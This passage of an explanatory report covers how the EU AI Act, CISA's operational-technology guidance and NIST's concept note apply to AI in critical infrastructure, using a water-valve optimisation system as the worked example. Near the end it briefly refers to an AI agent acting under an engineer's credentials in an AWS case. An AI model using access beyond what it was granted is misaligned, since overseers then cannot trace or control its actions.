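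A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person confirms each output. The Commission bases the classification on the system's intended purpose and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from it. Vendors can claim an exemption for some tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory work, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects few infrastructure systems to qualify, because directly protecting a network goes beyond such tasks.

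### Is the valve system high-risk?

If the utility is a critical entity, the classification depends largely on what a wrong recommendation could do. If mechanical regulators in the pipes keep the pressure between 2 and 6 bar whatever setting the operator accepts, a bad recommendation mostly wastes energy, and the system is probably an optimisation tool. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a comparable system that forecasts electricity demand, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. Without the regulators, accepting a bad setting could endanger customers, so the system would probably be high-risk even if its brochure mentioned only energy.

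A fixed limit on the system's authority can therefore make the operation safer and also release the vendor from its logging and oversight duties. This is reasonable as long as the limit works, but the utility then depends heavily on the regulators and should test them as carefully as it would have tested the AI.

The Commission's examples leave some classifications open to dispute. A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk, but one that warns grid operators of coming power cuts is not, because it is only one precaution among several. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. A real monitoring tool could easily fit both descriptions, and so could a system that recommends valve settings.

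The Commission wrote these draft guidelines before the July amendment. It released them on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and the final version is due by the end of the year (EU AI Regulation Decoded, *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines*, 2026). Even the final version will not bind the courts, so relying on one favourable example is risky for a vendor with a borderline system.

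The utility can also change a system's classification by using it for a new purpose, for example if it buys the valve system to save energy and later uses it to prevent burst pipes. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the utility takes over the provider's legal duties. Under the amended Act, the original vendor must then hand over documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the utility technical access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system.

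### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for Annex III by 16 months, and set a later date for Annex I.

| System | Date from which the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including safety components in the water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices that need a third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
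| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, even without a change |

The exception for older systems covers a type and model, including identical units sold later. If the vendor sells its first valve system in November 2027, a private utility could buy an identical one in 2031 that is exempt from the high-risk duties. This spares vendors from recertifying unchanged products but gives them a reason to delay major improvements. A city-owned utility should find out early whether it counts as a public authority.

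Some products in Annex I have separate arrangements. For aircraft, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so most of the Act would not apply directly to an AI successor to MCAS. The July amendment made a similar arrangement for machinery, and AI safety requirements specific to machinery are due by 2 August 2028.

### What the vendor and the utility must do

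Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the utility is the deployer. The July amendment did not change the articles in the table.

| Subject | Vendor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
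| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained people and give them authority and support (Article 26) |
| Accuracy and faults | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Follow the instructions and check that the input data it controls are suitable (Article 26) |
| Danger in use | Supply instructions and follow up problems | Inform the vendor and the authorities, and suspend use (Article 26) |

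Under Article 12, logs must help identify when the system becomes dangerous or has changed substantially, support the vendor's monitoring after the sale, and support the utility's own monitoring, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Article 12 does not list what an infrastructure system must record. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* suggests inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and changes made by users. With these records, an inspector could see, for example, that the system recommended opening valve 7 to 40% and that the operator chose 55%.

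Such a log needs little storage. The system makes 96 sets of recommendations a day, containing 1,152 individual recommendations, or about 211,000 in six months. At 2 kilobytes each, they take up roughly 420 megabytes. Six months may be too short, however, because repeated pressure swings can weaken a pipe that bursts a year later, when the earliest entries may be gone. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so the utility could justify keeping the log for years.

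Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Where appropriate, they need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. At the utility, stopping the AI at 03:00 leaves the valves in their night positions. By 07:00, when thousands of people are showering, pressure in the higher districts may be too low. A safe stop therefore has to include a daytime schedule that works without the AI.

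Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, but they are not compulsory. Vendors must state accuracy figures in the instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also deal with feedback loops, in which its biased outputs influence what it learns next.

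### The missing technical standards

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A vendor that follows a published standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the delay in these standards as one reason for postponing the rules. They also told the Commission to have the standards and other support ready in time for the new dates. Until the standards appear, each vendor has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of robustness is.

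The Commission must also publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the Act with existing product rules, and by 2 September 2027 on how to monitor systems after their sale. The second deadline is only three months before the duties of the valve system's vendor begin.

### Guidance on AI in physical plant

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as pumps, valves and traffic signals. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre. Their advice applies to a system whether or not it would be high-risk in the EU, and has four principles:

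1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, what data it needs and what role the vendor will have.
3. Establish clear responsibilities, test the system and follow existing security rules.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

Under the second principle, an operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. For the valve system, the alternative is a fixed daily schedule, which saves less energy but is easier to check. The agencies also recommend contracts that let the operator switch off AI features and require the vendor to report signs that the AI may give improper advice. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI does not give attackers a permanent way into the plant.

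The agencies hold that people are ultimately responsible for safety. They advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Where AI changes how a process is controlled, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or points at which a person must step in. If a system only makes recommendations, operators can use their existing procedure for approving changes.

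The guidance is more specific than the AI Act about operating without the AI component. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. They recommend training staff to check the AI's outputs by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

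The utility could have the valve system return to its fixed schedule if more than four of the 40 sensors stop reporting, or if the measured pressure differs from the prediction by more than 0.5 bar for half an hour. These figures are invented, and the utility would have to find suitable ones by testing. A sensor stuck at a plausible value would not meet the first condition and might not meet the second, so staff would still need to compare readings from neighbouring sensors.

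The agencies' firmest position is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because the models can invent plausible but false information. They note that operators typically use language models in business systems, on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. Under this guidance, the utility could use a language model to summarise maintenance reports, but not to decide whether to shut down a water main. The agencies do not specify an error rate that would change their position. Their caution seems justified for now, because the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested were poor at distinguishing their correct answers from their mistakes.

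A language model that only explains the valve recommendations makes no decision, but a false explanation could persuade an operator to accept a dangerous setting. The agencies list false information given to decision-makers as a separate risk, so the utility should at least show the actual sensor readings next to the explanation.

For audits, the agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and recording its actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. This would avoid the confusion caused when an AI agent uses an engineer's credentials, as in the AWS case.

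### NIST's plan for a profile

In April 2026, NIST announced that it would write a profile for critical infrastructure, a version of its AI Risk Management Framework adapted to that field. According to the two-page *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile will cover the sector's need for deterministic behaviour (the same input always leads to the same output), explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. It should also help operators explain their needs to developers and suppliers.

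The note lists examples of AI systems with features that can make them more trustworthy. They include monitoring systems that check for conditions outside their verified range, and robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, an idea close to Simplex. The example closest to the valve system is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully when conditions worsen and alerts its human supervisors.

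These are examples, so operators have nothing to comply with yet. NIST's project page, *Concept Note*, last updated on 7 April 2026, offers the note and a mailing list but no draft of the profile. The profile is meant to guide operators, and the framework it builds on is voluntary.

### The three texts compared

| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | CISA and partners | NIST's concept note |
|---|---|---|---|
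| Bounded authority | People can override and stop the system; no set limits on its actions | Little active control without a person; safety thresholds | Tested guardrails for AI agents, as an example |
| Observability | People can notice anomalies; the vendor states accuracy; the utility monitors use | Monitoring of inputs and outputs; detection of drift; known rates of false alarms | Monitoring for conditions outside the verified range, as an example |
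| Auditability | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Timestamped logs with a separate identity for the AI | Traceable reasons for recommendations, as an example |
| Fallback | A safe stop where appropriate; backup plans are optional | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, as topics |
| Binding? | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | No | No, and the profile does not exist yet |

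The AI Act's requirements are weakest on limiting an AI system's authority. A vendor that gives the operator a button to reject recommendations has met an important part of Article 14, even if the valves would carry out any setting the operator accepts. The general duty to manage risks in Article 9 may lead the vendor to add fixed limits, but none of the articles on logs, oversight and robustness requires them. The utility should install the pressure regulators whether or not the Act requires them.

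The utility can combine the remaining requirements without much conflict. The pressure regulators limit the pressure, and the control room shows the predicted and measured pressure side by side. The log records each recommendation under the AI's own name, along with the operator's response. If the AI fails, the valves follow the fixed schedule, which staff practise using several times a year. A utility outside the EU could adopt the same arrangement on the agencies' advice alone, but nobody would check whether it had.

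### Duties without numbers

Lawyers have criticised the Act's requirements as hard to apply. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. For the valve system, for example, one vendor states that its pressure predictions are within 0.2 bar in 95% of cases, and another states 0.5 bar in 90% of cases. Both have declared their accuracy, but Article 15 sets no minimum against which to judge either figure.

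The usual argument for keeping numbers out of the law is that no single figure could suit a hiring tool, a sepsis model and a water network. Standards can set different values for different uses, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage better ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. This is a good argument, but it depends on someone setting the numbers elsewhere, and the standards are late.

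Voluntary guidance does not fill the gap either. In an invented example, CISA and its partners assess AI that predicts failures of an industrial generator. They set targets of 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but ask only that false alarms be "rare". The utility will have to set its own limit in the purchase contract, for example no more than two false alarms a week.

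### Oversight on paper

A utility could comply with Article 26 on paper by naming a trained operator who then approves every recommendation. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all 96 daily sets of recommendations takes almost five hours. An operator who also answers the phone and watches the chlorine dose will probably start skipping checks. The Act requires competence, training, authority and support, but sets no maximum workload or minimum time for a decision. The experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest that training and time do not fully solve the problem.

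The Act does require effective oversight, and inspectors can use logs to detect when oversight has become a formality. For example, they would have good reason to ask questions if an operator accepted 5,000 recommendations in a row, each within four seconds. Vendors also cannot avoid the other duties by adding a token reviewer, because human involvement alone does not change a system's classification.

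The utility could test the operator's oversight in a simulator by mixing 20 dangerous recommendations into an ordinary shift and counting how many the operator rejects. If the operator catches only 14, the utility cannot rely on the operator's review alone. No article requires such a test, although it would be stronger evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

### The cost of compliance

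EU lawmakers concede that the compliance burden has been heavier than they expected, and they attribute this to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The July amendment simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies. It also lets the Commission limit some duties for Annex I products where other EU laws already give equivalent protection.

At the utility, staff time costs far more than storage. Five hours of checking a day is roughly one full-time job, which may cancel out the energy savings. But the Act allows oversight to vary with the risk. If the pressure regulators make small changes harmless, the operator could review only the sets that move a valve by more than a tenth of its range. If that is one set in eight, the work falls to 36 minutes a day.

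Postponing the rules also has drawbacks, though for other people. Until December 2027, utilities can install valve systems without the high-risk duties, and many of these systems may remain exempt as long as their design doesn't change. The European Parliament and Council argue that applying the rules before the standards exist would raise costs without good reason. This argument is persuasive for formal assessments, but vendors can build in a log or a stop button without a European standard.

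### Logs that outsiders cannot inspect

The Act leaves the logs with the vendor and the utility, the two parties that an incident might embarrass. Authorities can request them, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 give no access to a customer who fell ill or to an independent researcher. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions about them, but it excludes critical infrastructure. The July amendment gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers to demand access to systems and order companies to preserve data. But these powers mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, so a national authority would usually supervise the valve system.

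Publishing the full logs would be a mistake, because detailed records of valve positions and pressures would help someone who wanted to damage the network. The agencies behind the guidance on operational technology advise operators to protect such data.

But people outside the company could still check the logs without making them public. After an incident, an independent engineer could examine them under a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings without the valve positions. To guard against later changes to the logs, the utility could also regularly send the regulator the latest code from a tamper-evident log, which reveals nothing about the network. The Act allows both arrangements but doesn't require them, so the utility would have to write them into its contract with the vendor before an incident.
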